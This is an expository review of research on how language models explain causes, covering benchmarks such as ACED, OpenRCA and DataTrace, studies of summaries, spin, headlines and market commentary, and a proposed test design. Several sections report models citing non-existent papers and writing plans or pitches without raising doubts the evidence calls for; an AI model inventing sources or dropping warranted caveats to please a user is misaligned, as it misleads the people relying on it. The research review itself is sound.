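A good explanation can include a story. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that people learn much of what they know about causes from instruction and storytelling, and that a description from a trusted teacher can be as useful as direct experience. A story can also include details that a list of facts leaves out, such as the order of events and the steps between a cause and its effect. These details can become causal evidence if someone checks them.

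In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that software should explain its predictions as narratives, because people find connected accounts easier to understand than lists. They quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon's condition that an explanatory narrative "must involve events that are causally relevant" to the outcome, not just events that came before it.

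Their own example shows how easily a narrative can go beyond its evidence. A program rates someone as a good credit risk, and a standard method scores how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the rating. In the recommended narrative, the program "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back, and other facts build on that shift. The narrative added this sequence, since the scores only measure how much each fact contributed to a total.

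Cedro and Martens also propose ways to measure how narrative a text is. One uses perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a language model finds a text, and compares the original with a version whose sentences are in random order:

continuity = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

If shuffling raises the perplexity from 30 to 39, the score is 0.3. A list of unrelated facts should score close to zero, because its order hardly matters. The score is a reasonable measure of form, but it depends only on the text. An account of the shop's lost parking would get the same score whether its customers had come by car or on foot.

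Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, calls an explanation coherent if its steps are consistent with one another, and grounded if its causal claims match what happens when someone acts on them. The paper also borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's similar distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori suspects that training on human preferences favours the lovely ones.

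Most of the story tests measure neither grounding nor likelihood. To get full marks on Yamin and colleagues' stories, a model has to accept, only because it happens in the story, that a lack of sleep made someone cheerful. Joshi and colleagues' experiment is an exception. They counted it as an error to infer causation from the order of events alone, even though the earlier event was the cause in the hidden design.

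Someone asking about a real event needs a model with both skills. Suppose the shop's former customer gives a model a newspaper article in which a reporter claims that the car ban drove the shop out of business. A model that has mastered these tests could report that claim accurately, even if the article described events in reverse order and was full of irrelevant detail. It might still miss that the reporter had spoken only to the shop's owner.

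## Tests in which the model must gather the evidence itself

A model that suspects the newspaper article is one-sided needs more evidence, such as the shop's accounts or the rents on the street. Most of the tests so far give the model its evidence, but some newer ones require the model to ask for it. Many of these use a simulated system, because the tester then knows the true cause and can change any part of the system and run it again.

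### Checking an explanation by replaying events

A simulated shop normally earns 100 a week and needs at least 60 to survive. A retail park reduces its earnings by 30 and a car ban reduces them by 20, so it earns 50 and closes. If the tester removes the car ban and reruns the same year with the same weather and random events, the shop earns 70 and survives. The tester can see both potential outcomes for one shop, which is impossible on a real street. If a model blames the owner's new window display, the tester can remove the display and show that the shop still closes.

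Replaying can also show that a model has identified the right causes but combined them wrongly. The retail park alone would leave the shop with 70 and the car ban alone with 80, so the shop closes only if both happen. A model might write that either is enough. That rule fits every simulated town that has both or neither, and a diagram of what influences what would look the same under either rule. But the model's rule predicts the wrong outcome when the tester reruns the year with only one of them.

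*ReplaySCM* (2026) is a benchmark in which the model must state the mechanism as rules that a computer can run. The tester then applies those rules to new interventions. A model can give a plausible explanation, or a plausible set of causal links, and still fail this test. The systems are small and have only yes-or-no variables, all of which the model can observe. This makes exact checking possible, but real settings are much more complex.

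### A failing greenhouse and 15 experiments

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built larger systems with hidden causes. In their main test, the output of a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The model can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls and see what happens to a new batch of 400. It can also run code on the data.

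The names, units and background are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random. In one greenhouse, yield has fallen because irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day instead of the best setting, 25.6. The low setting causes a micronutrient problem, which then causes leaf damage. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with yield only because of a confounder, the planting batch. The same names could have different causal roles in another greenhouse, so a model can't rely on what it has read about irrigation.

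Chen and colleagues score the repair and the causal account separately. The score for the repair is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

benefit = (output with this repair − output with no repair) / (output with the best repair − output with no repair)

In the greenhouse, the best irrigation setting raises yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. A repair that reached 900 would score 0.6. The pass mark is 0.9, which here means a yield of about 1,005.

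For the causal account, the model must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, which in the greenhouse is dead leaf tissue. It must also list the decoys, which are signals that correlate with output only through a confounder, and say whether each control that acts on the cause raises or lowers output. The score is an average, and the pass mark is 0.8. With one such control and two decoys, a model that misses one decoy but gets everything else right scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.83, and passes. A model whose only mistake is naming the wrong marker scores 0.67 and fails.

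The separate scores matter because a repair can work even if the explanation is wrong. For example, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

ACED's replays measure average output in a new batch, so they don't show whether a particular damaged plant would have been healthy with more water. A simulator could check this by rerunning the same plant with more water and the same random factors.

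### Repairs that work and explanations that don't

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 systems, running the three best models three times each. The table also includes a simple scripted procedure, which is not expected to explain anything.

| | Repair worked | Repair worked and causal account passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 17% |
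| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 2% |
| Script that tests the strongest correlates | 51% | – |

The ranking of models is fairly rough, because Sol's joint success rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs on the same systems. Fewer than half of Opus's successful repairs came with a correct causal account, so a tester who checked only the repairs would greatly overestimate how well it understood what had gone wrong.

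The script measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then looks for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The script did about as well as the best model, though it had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. Correlations are often useful for choosing what to test, if the investigator then runs the experiment.

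Neither the script nor the models could reliably repair systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. Opus repaired 2% of 60 such systems in a larger run, Astra repaired one in 18 attempts, and Sol repaired none. The models rarely recommended a repair for both causes. This is worrying because real shops and firms often have several problems at once, and a story about one cause can sound complete. The pass mark makes the result look a little worse than it is, since a repair that recovers half the loss gets no credit.

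Difficulty in combining controls is not the whole reason. When two controls worked mainly as a pair, Astra succeeded in 61% of attempts and Sol in 50%, but Opus succeeded in only 3%.

The models did far better when Chen and colleagues posed the causal question for them. A separate part of ACED consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, and the model can request data before answering. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one way of organising the work, while models that guessed without data got about half right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on these questions, although it repaired almost nothing when it had to pose the question itself.

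Chen and colleagues conclude that answering a specified causal question well doesn't guarantee success at investigating a failing system. Gemini's results support this, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two parts of ACED differ in other ways. For example, the question-and-answer systems contain no hidden causes, and the model has only four turns. GPT-6 Astra led on repairs but scored between 62% and 94% on the easy questions, so the interface affects the results too.

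Models also claimed too much in other simulated tests. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave models a limited number of interventions and asked them to draw the causal links. The models drew too many, while a classical statistical procedure drew fewer and was right more often. On a score that rewards true links and penalises false ones, the procedure got 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32%, GPT-5.4 got 23% and a random diagram got 24%. Deb and colleagues present these results more as a check on the benchmark than as a verdict on the models. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in 14 scenarios and found that correlations misled them, especially when the data involved biased selection, measurement error or hidden confounders.

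### Where the investigations stopped

ACED's simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final repair, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. These are the shares of systems in which each model reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested a true cause on its own | Tested it in the right direction | Tried a working repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% |
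| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% |

The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control, but then failed to find the right dose or a second control. Opus more often failed to test a relevant control in isolation, or changed it in the wrong direction.

Once a model had tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that models stick to a preferred explanation when an experiment contradicts it, at least when they ran the experiment themselves and the result was clear. But the models gave a correct causal account for only 55% of the working repairs.

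Some of the failures were due to limited memory. In the standard test, a model sees only its latest result, its own notes, and whatever it retrieves by running code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues showed the models the full history, Astra's joint success rose from 41% to 56%, but Sol's didn't improve.

### Diagnosing software failures

Engineers face a similar problem when a large website breaks. Suppose customers can't pay because a database has run out of memory. The payment service may set off the most alarms, even though the fault is in the database.

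OpenRCA, a benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, contains 335 failures in telecoms, banking and online-market systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records. To get full marks, a model must name the faulty component, the time the failure began and the reason for it. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested five models that are now old, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models got between 3.9% and 12.5% of the cases fully right.

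Kim and colleagues then looked for errors in all 1,675 runs. In 71% of them, the model gave the data a coherent meaning that the values didn't support, and in 40% it mistook a symptom for the cause. Prompts that described these errors didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, which acknowledged the warnings and then made the same mistakes. These results come closest in this section to showing a model following a plausible story instead of the evidence. However, the 71% may include simple misreadings, and another language model did the initial sorting, which people then checked.

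They blame the software framework that all five models shared, but a weakness common to language models would produce the same pattern. They would have needed to vary the framework to distinguish the two explanations. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Beyond Fault Localization*, using another benchmark where the model only has to name the faulty service. With the same Qwen model, accuracy ranged from 43% to 80% across nine frameworks. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the better frameworks raised accuracy from 79% to 90%, so both the framework and the model matter.

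A high score on such a benchmark doesn't always require causal reasoning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing public datasets, the faulty service also shows the most prominent symptom. A program that always picked the service with the most prominent symptom would therefore often be right.

### Right answers without the evidence

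Several of the newer diagnosis tests score the final answer separately from the evidence or causal path behind it. Testers can do this when they planted the fault themselves, because they can trace its effects forwards to the symptom instead of guessing the cause from the symptom. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the original benchmark, labels 500 cases this way. Across 11 models, the answer included at least one faulty service in 76% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. The models named exactly the right set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases.

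Lu and colleagues similarly found that even when Sonnet 4.6 named the right service, its reconstruction of the links between services averaged only 0.67, on a scale where 1 means finding every link and inventing none. In 54% of its 50 failed runs, it never tested a link that its explanation relied on. In 42%, it relied too heavily on the most prominent signal. Only 4% of the failures involved neglecting to check that the supposed cause came before the symptom, so checking the order was not enough to prevent a wrong diagnosis.

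*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) also checks what the model looked at. In its worked example, a company's dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million because a table of exchange rates supplies the previous day's rates. The evidence path runs from that table through the payments to the revenue figures. One investigator opens the relevant tables and follows the path. Another reads only the dashboard and a log, then guesses that the exchange rates are the cause. Both name the right cause, but the guess counts as unsupported because it rests on less than half of the path.

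Seven models named the right cause in 48% of attempts on average, and about 18% of those correct answers were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, with 69% correct and 59% both correct and supported.

These figures probably overstate the guessing. All 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message, and none from the 105 correctly diagnosed cases in which a number was silently wrong. An error message that points to the faulty column is evidence too, even if the model doesn't open every table on the path. The figures could also miss some guessing, because a model can open a table and ignore it. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows which evidence a model inspected, not whether it affected the answer.

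### Asking for a patient's symptoms and test results

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, October 2026) compared how well a model diagnosed cases from a complete medical record and how well it did when it had to request evidence one piece at a time. The main study used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record, so a lack of medical knowledge could not easily explain its failures when it had to request the evidence.

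In another condition, the model saw the whole record without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone. Ling calls this "hindsight", although the model isn't told how the case ended.

| Number of requests or selected facts | Model asks for evidence | Model selects evidence from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% correct | 73.5% correct |
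| 12 | 52.5% correct | 77.3% correct |

Part of the gap arose because only 58.7% of the requests produced a new fact. Another 25.3% repeated something the model already knew, and 16% asked for information that the case didn't contain. But when Ling gave the model the same number of facts in both conditions, the gap after three requests was still about 30 points, so the model was often asking for the wrong things. Giving it a menu of possible requests didn't change its accuracy.

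Ling then added a missing fact to cases the model had got wrong. Adding the fact the model had ranked most useful after seeing the whole record corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. So the model could often use the decisive evidence if somebody supplied it.

The comparison is still harder on the asking model than it looks. A model that sees the whole record knows which tests came back abnormal, while one that has to ask must choose tests before it knows their results. A good doctor who had to choose tests this way would also do worse, and the study doesn't include doctors for comparison. Ling accepts that some of the gap may be unavoidable.

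### Poor search or belief in a story?

A model can fail ACED without ever believing a false explanation. It might test the right control at the wrong dose, forget an earlier result or run out of experiments. When Opus had 30 experiments instead of 15, its joint success rose from 17% to 30%. The limit of 15 is arbitrary, since a real engineer might be able to afford hundreds of cheap tests or only one expensive one. The low scores therefore measure performance under a particular limit, not how often models believe false explanations.

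A plausible story could still influence which experiments a model runs. In a greenhouse task, a model may spend its first five experiments on fertiliser because fertiliser seems likely to matter, and the record of those experiments won't show why it started there. Chen and colleagues say that separating failures of causal reasoning, statistics and search would take further controlled experiments. One option is to run the same hidden system twice, first with familiar names in their usual roles and then with the names shuffled. If the model tests different controls in the two runs, the names are affecting its search.

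Shuffling the names in ACED makes background knowledge useless by design, so the scores may understate how well a model would investigate a real greenhouse. Someone who knows greenhouses can start with the likely controls and ignore most of the 25. Relying on remembered knowledge is a mistake when a text or an experiment contradicts it, but it is a sensible way to choose what to test first. Chen and colleagues suggest adding systems in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

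The closure has already happened, so the shop's customer can't offer a model any experiments. The model can only request evidence, which makes Ling's test a closer match to this case than ACED. A good investigator would ask when the rent went up and whether takings fell in the week the cars left. A model that would treat those facts as important in a complete file may still never request them.

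## What models write when asked to explain, summarise or advise

People who ask a model why something happened usually want text they can use, perhaps in a report, a headline or a proposal to their boss. A model that spots the confounder in a short test item may still leave it out of that text, so researchers have also studied how models answer open-ended requests. The researchers made up these requests themselves, so their results show how models respond to certain kinds of request, but not how often real users receive such answers.

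### Advice for a management meeting

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models stay cautious about causal claims when someone wants business advice. It used six scenarios about organisations that had adopted generative AI. In one, consultants wrote reports in 40% less time after their firm introduced AI tools. In another, firms that invested more in AI tended to cut a larger share of their staff (a correlation of 0.61). Neither figure shows what AI caused. The consulting firm may have improved its workflow at the same time, and the firms that invested most may have been in industries that were already shrinking.

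Each scenario came with two requests. The academic request was to "examine the following data academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships" and then say whether the data showed that AI had produced the result. The management request was for help with a decision, a plan or a proposal. Each of four models answered every request ten times, for a total of 480 answers. Okumura scored the answers from 0 to 3 and counted a 2 or 3 as cautious. The examples here apply the scale to the shop.

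| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as a cause | The car ban closed the shop |
| 1 | Adds only a general reservation | Treat this as a rough guide |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | Trade on the street may already have been falling |
| 3 | Explains what the evidence can't show without a proper comparison | We would need to know how similar shops did on streets that kept their cars |

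In a second run, Okumura repeated the management requests and followed every answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column gives the share of incautious answers that became cautious.

| Model | Cautious, academic request | Cautious, management request | Became cautious on reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
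| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious, but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses their caution in practical settings. Five of the six management requests asked for a recommendation or a rationale, and only 1 of the 200 answers to those five was cautious.

### What the management requests left out

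The figure of 1 in 200 is much less striking than it looks, because the five requests behind it contained no statistics. Okumura writes in the method description that both versions of each scenario presented identical statistics, but the full wording in an appendix shows that these requests left them out. Each answer came from a new conversation, so the model had never seen the statistics and could hardly warn that a correlation might be misleading. In one request, the user says only that the company would like to adopt AI agents and asks where to start.

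The sixth management request was the only one that gave the models any evidence, the 40% saving in report-writing time. The question was how the company should judge whether to follow the consulting firm's example. Although the request didn't mention causes, 34 of the 40 answers were cautious. The other six all came from Gemini.

Okumura attributes the difference to the type of question. Asking how to judge something leaves the decision open, while asking how to win approval for it assumes the decision is right. This may well matter, but the request that left the decision open was also the only one with a statistic in it, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Okumura left the statistics out of the other five requests on purpose, arguing that restating them would change the information as well as the framing, but leaving them out also changes the information. Restoring them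 would show how much of the drop was due to the framing.

The academic request has the opposite problem. It practically dictates a cautious answer by telling the model to think about causal relationships and then asking whether the data establish one. The instruction to reconsider gives a similar hint. Okumura points out that it doesn't name any particular confounder, so the models had to supply their own. But there was no comparison with a plain "please reconsider", and models sometimes change an answer just because a user seems doubtful. None of the six scenarios contained a well-supported causal claim either, so adding doubts could only improve a model's score.

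The study also effectively compares only six pairs of requests, all in Japanese and all about adopting AI, because ten answers to the same request are not ten separate tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Opus's own answers to management requests. The missing statistics are a much bigger problem than possible bias in the scoring, which might shift a few scores but is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 17%.

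### Ability and default behaviour

The results are good evidence that the models can name specific alternative explanations for a business statistic when told to think about causes. All four usually did, though Gemini did so less reliably.

They support a narrower conclusion. If someone asks for a plan or a pitch and offers no evidence, these models usually write it without raising any specific doubt about whether the plan will work. This default is still a weakness. One request was "How should we explain the expected benefits in order to obtain approval?" A good adviser would point out that the benefits need evidence before anyone promises them to an investment committee.

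Many of the answers did contain a milder warning. Sonnet's average score implies that between 32 and 42 of its 50 answers to the requests without statistics scored 1, the score for a general reservation. The scale may also miss some useful forms of caution. A plan that starts with a small trial in one department could score 0 or 1 if it doesn't mention a comparison group or another possible explanation, even though the company might learn more from the trial than from a paragraph about confounding.

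The right amount of caution depends on the request. If a campaigner asks for a leaflet arguing that the car ban closed the shop, a model can write it, but it should also tell the campaigner that nobody has shown that the ban caused the closure.

### Asking for evidence of a belief

People also ask models to find support for something they already believe. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) told eight models to imagine they were researchers trying to provide evidence for a medical claim, such as that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. The models had to say whether such evidence existed and, if so, cite three papers. Clinicians had judged 11 of the 17 claims supported and six unsupported.

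Most of the models accepted all 11 supported claims, but every model accepted three to five of the six unsupported ones. The question's wording pushes models towards "yes", so a more neutral question might have led to more rejections. Six unsupported claims are also too few to rank the models.

The citations were worse than the verdicts. Of the 369 papers the models cited, only 103 existed and only 67 supported the claim. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and some answered without searching the web. A current model with a search tool would probably invent far fewer papers. It could still present real papers that report an association as evidence of a cause, though Ahmed and colleagues found few cases of this.

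### Headlines from correlations

A headline has little room for caveats. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked three models to write headlines for 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. Carro and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts in the same study as their useless-pill test. The table shows how often headlines in the larger test made a causal claim, counting hedged claims such as "might be affecting".

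| Model | Writing as a journalist | Writing as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |

For comparison, an earlier study found that 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause. But the models were given joke abstracts and had to make their headlines catchy. One abstract describes a "shockingly electrifying relationship" between Will Smith's films and electricity generation in Kosovo. A model that calls the films "the surprising force" behind Kosovo's electricity may just be continuing the joke, and few readers would believe it. Abstracts about diet or medicine would be a fairer test, because readers could easily take a causal headline seriously.

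The wording of the abstracts affected the two models differently. When an abstract said that correlation does not imply causation, 85.7% of Sonnet's headlines reported only a correlation, compared with 71.7% when the abstract used causal language. The warning made no useful difference to GPT-4o mini, which, when writing as a journalist, produced slightly more causal headlines for abstracts with the warning than for those with causal language.

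In the smaller test, all three models wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the finding as causal, and the increase was largest for GPT-4o mini. Even then, Sonnet wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two models had written without the false description. It is not known how newer models would do.

### Summaries that go further than the study

A summary can exaggerate a finding by applying it to cases the study didn't cover or by presenting a correlation as a cause. Suppose a study reports that "in the 12 towns we examined, more shops closed on car-free streets".

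| Summary | Covers more cases than the study? | Adds a causal claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Shops on car-free streets close more often | Yes | No |
| In the 12 towns, removing cars closed shops | No | Yes |
| Removing cars closes shops | Yes | Yes |

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the first kind of exaggeration by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without quantifying it ("statins reduce heart attacks"), reported the result in the present tense or recommended an action.

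Another comparison, covering only versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek, used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for a medical journal. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, this ratio would imply about 76% for the models, which is about twice as often rather than nearly five times.

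Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised all 100, 65 of its summaries contained one after a simple request, and 80 did after an explicit instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries from the three Claude models, however, were not significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain such conclusions.

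Most of these changes have little to do with causation. If a randomised trial found that a drug reduced deaths, writing that it "reduces" deaths extends the same causal claim to more people. Recommendations do depend on causation, because advising someone to take a drug makes sense only if the drug works. However, the most common change was from a quantified statement to an unquantified one. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may well have been.

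Readers may then generalise the claim further. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed people and models 18 research conclusions in different wordings. Lay people took unquantified statements to be broader and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that the models' ratings would be lower than lay people's. So if a scientist writes "statins reduce heart attacks" with a particular group of patients in mind, a reader might take it to apply to nearly everyone, even if a model has copied the sentence faithfully.

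The source may already overstate the result. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly different parts of journal articles stated their main finding. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. Models often can't read past a paywall, so they may see only the abstract. Thelwall didn't test whether this makes their answers overconfident, but it seems likely.

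### Spin in medical trials

Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment sound more beneficial than the results justify. One breast cancer trial found no clear difference in how long two treatments held back the disease. Its abstract concluded that one treatment was "at least as effective" as the other, while a version without spin said that it was "not more effective". Both statements fit the result, but the first makes the treatment sound better.

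*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts like these, all describing cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measure. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. In an earlier study, cancer specialists had rated the same pairs and given the versions with spin an average of 0.71 points more. Spin raised the ratings of all 22 models by more than that.

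The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, yet spin affected its ratings more than it affected the specialists'. This is stronger evidence than Okumura's that a model can detect a weakness in a text without taking it into account, because both versions of each abstract report the same trial.

The versions with and without spin don't always report the same facts. In the breast cancer example, the version without spin leaves out a measure that slightly favoured treatment A and adds the number of deaths. Spin works partly by selecting results, so removing it changes which results the reader sees. Some difference between the ratings is therefore reasonable, but probably not as much as the models showed.

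The models also carried the spin into their summaries, where someone who hadn't read the abstract would have no way of noticing it. Yun and colleagues had the models summarise the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level, then used three models to rate the treatments from the summaries alone. The ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

The trials were randomised, so this kind of spin does not involve mistaking correlation for causation. The result is still relevant to the shop, because a confident newspaper article may influence a model's explanation even if the model could list the article's weaknesses when asked. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect of spin, so asking for the weaknesses first may help.

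### Explaining why a market moved

Causes are particularly easy to invent in market commentary, because the writer knows whether prices rose or fell and can always find news from the same day to cite as the reason.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, automated this kind of explanation using prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Yu and colleagues gave a model a price change and news articles from the three days before it. The model estimated how likely each article was to explain the change, and could also answer that none did.

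One contract was about whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates in December 2025. Its price rose from 69 to 84 cents after an article reported that the bank would consider the pros and cons of a rate rise. The model gave this article a score of 0.95 out of 1. The article is a plausible explanation for the price change, since it came first, concerned the same decision and could have made traders expect a rate rise. But traders may have been reacting to something else that day, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove causation.

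Another contract was about whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000. When the contract's price fell from 32 to 22.5 cents, the model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. The fall later reversed. The model also often chose this article to explain moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether they had gone up or down. The article was on the right subject, but it fits a rise and a fall equally well, so it doesn't explain either.

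The share of moves attributed to news varied widely by model, from 11.9% for a large Qwen model to 47.8% for a smaller one. Nobody knows the true figure, but many moves may have had no cause in the news. On one of the two platforms, 42% of large moves later reversed, which could reflect trading activity more than news. A user who asks why Ethereum fell implies that there is a reason to find, so it is important that a model can answer "nothing in the news explains this".

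Yu and colleagues trained a small model on these explanations and tested it on predicting later price moves. On the platform Kalshi, it got the direction right for 84.5% of the moves that the larger model had linked to news, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5. But the larger model had picked out those moves after seeing what happened, so they were probably the ones where the news matched the direction of the move. Across all moves on Kalshi, the small model got 58.9% right and GPT-5.5 got 56.4%.

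In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of 937 news events and the previous 63 trading days of 20 market indicators, such as the prices of funds that track gold and oil. The models drew a diagram predicting how each event would affect the markets, with a sentence explaining every link. Another model then forecast the markets from past prices, with and without the diagram.

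The diagrams mostly didn't help. The average forecasting error changed by between −3.7% and +4.5%, depending on which model had drawn them. Diagrams based on what the markets did next reduced the error by 13.6%, so the forecasting model could use a good diagram. But no model could be expected to match diagrams drawn with hindsight. A correct causal account might also fail to improve a forecast if prices had already adjusted to the news.

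In Llama 3.1 8B's written explanations, 58% of the sentences about an event's direct effects were exact repeats of sentences it had used for other events. It wrote "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand" about several events, including two for which market analysts had described forces that could weaken or offset that demand. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never repeated a sentence about direct effects, but varied wording doesn't make an explanation more accurate.

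Some explanations also contradicted the diagrams they came with. When a British minister refused to rule out sanctions against China, Llama wrote that the dollar would strengthen as investors looked for safety, but in the diagram it marked the effect on the dollar as negative. The forecasting model received only the diagram, so it got the opposite prediction to the one in the written explanation.

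## A test design that varies evidence and story separately

Each of the tests so far covers part of the problem. Du and colleagues' experiment with brand names came closest to separating evidence from story, but it had only four cases. A fuller test would vary the evidence, the story and knowledge of the outcome in the same cases. The design below is a proposal for such a test. Nobody has run it, so the model's answers in the worked examples are invented.

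### Four versions of one closure

Suppose a county bans cars from some of its shopping streets. Within a year, 90 of the 300 shops on those streets close (30%), compared with 30 of the 300 shops on other streets (10%). A tester can change one sentence to make these figures strong or weak evidence that the ban caused the extra closures. In the strong version, the county chose the streets by lottery. In the weak version, it chose the streets that were already losing shops fastest, so the extra closures might have happened anyway.

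The tester then describes one shop on a car-free street, either as a bare chronology or as a story.

| Bare chronology | Story |
|---|---|
| 12 January: the owner, like most shopkeepers in the county, speaks against the car ban at a public meeting. 3 March: workmen remove the parking bays outside the shop door. 28 September: the shop closes for good. | On 12 January the owner stood up at a public meeting and, like most shopkeepers in the county, begged officials to let the cars stay. On 3 March workmen took out the parking bays outside the shop door. On 28 September the owner locked that door for the last time. |

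Both texts give the same facts in the same order. The story's main character wants something and loses, which makes the ban feel like the cause, even though the story doesn't say that customers stayed away or that the ban closed the shop. An owner who objected alone might have known something unusual about the shop, so in both texts other shopkeepers object too.

Combining two kinds of evidence with two kinds of text gives four versions. The model gets each version in a new conversation, with the same request and closure rates. Including the rates every time avoids the problem with Okumura's management requests, most of which left out the statistics.

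OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes a similar experiment on people acting as jurors, in which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie changed the order of the statements from a trial. Guilty verdicts were most common, at 78%, when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of its story and the defence's evidence came witness by witness. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that a consistent and plausible story sways jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of inferences. If people do this, a story effect in models would not be surprising.

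### Keeping evidence out of the story

It is hard to write a story that adds no evidence. A detail such as an empty shop in April suggests that customers stayed away, which is evidence about the mechanism.

*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has a good method for preventing this. Deng and colleagues generated a direct explanation and a story from the same list of causal facts, and kept their lengths within 10% of each other. A program then checked both texts for missing facts and unsupported causal claims, and researchers read them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the wording still differed. The direct texts used terms like "common cause", while the stories made some relationships stand out through the order of events.

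For the shop, readers who haven't seen the list of facts could write down everything they learn from each text. The tester would then remove or add details until the two lists matched. Words like "so" and "finally" need particular care because they can imply a cause.

A story can also be evidence because somebody chose to tell it. A neighbour who describes the closure as a tragedy about parking presumably thinks parking mattered, and may have watched the shop decline. The prompt should therefore state that a program wrote the text from a list of facts, using no other information about the shop.

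Two extra versions would help show what the model is responding to. The first adds vivid but irrelevant details, such as the colour of the shopfront and the rain on the night of the meeting. If these raise the model's rating as much as the story does, then the increase comes from length or vividness rather than from the way the story connects events.

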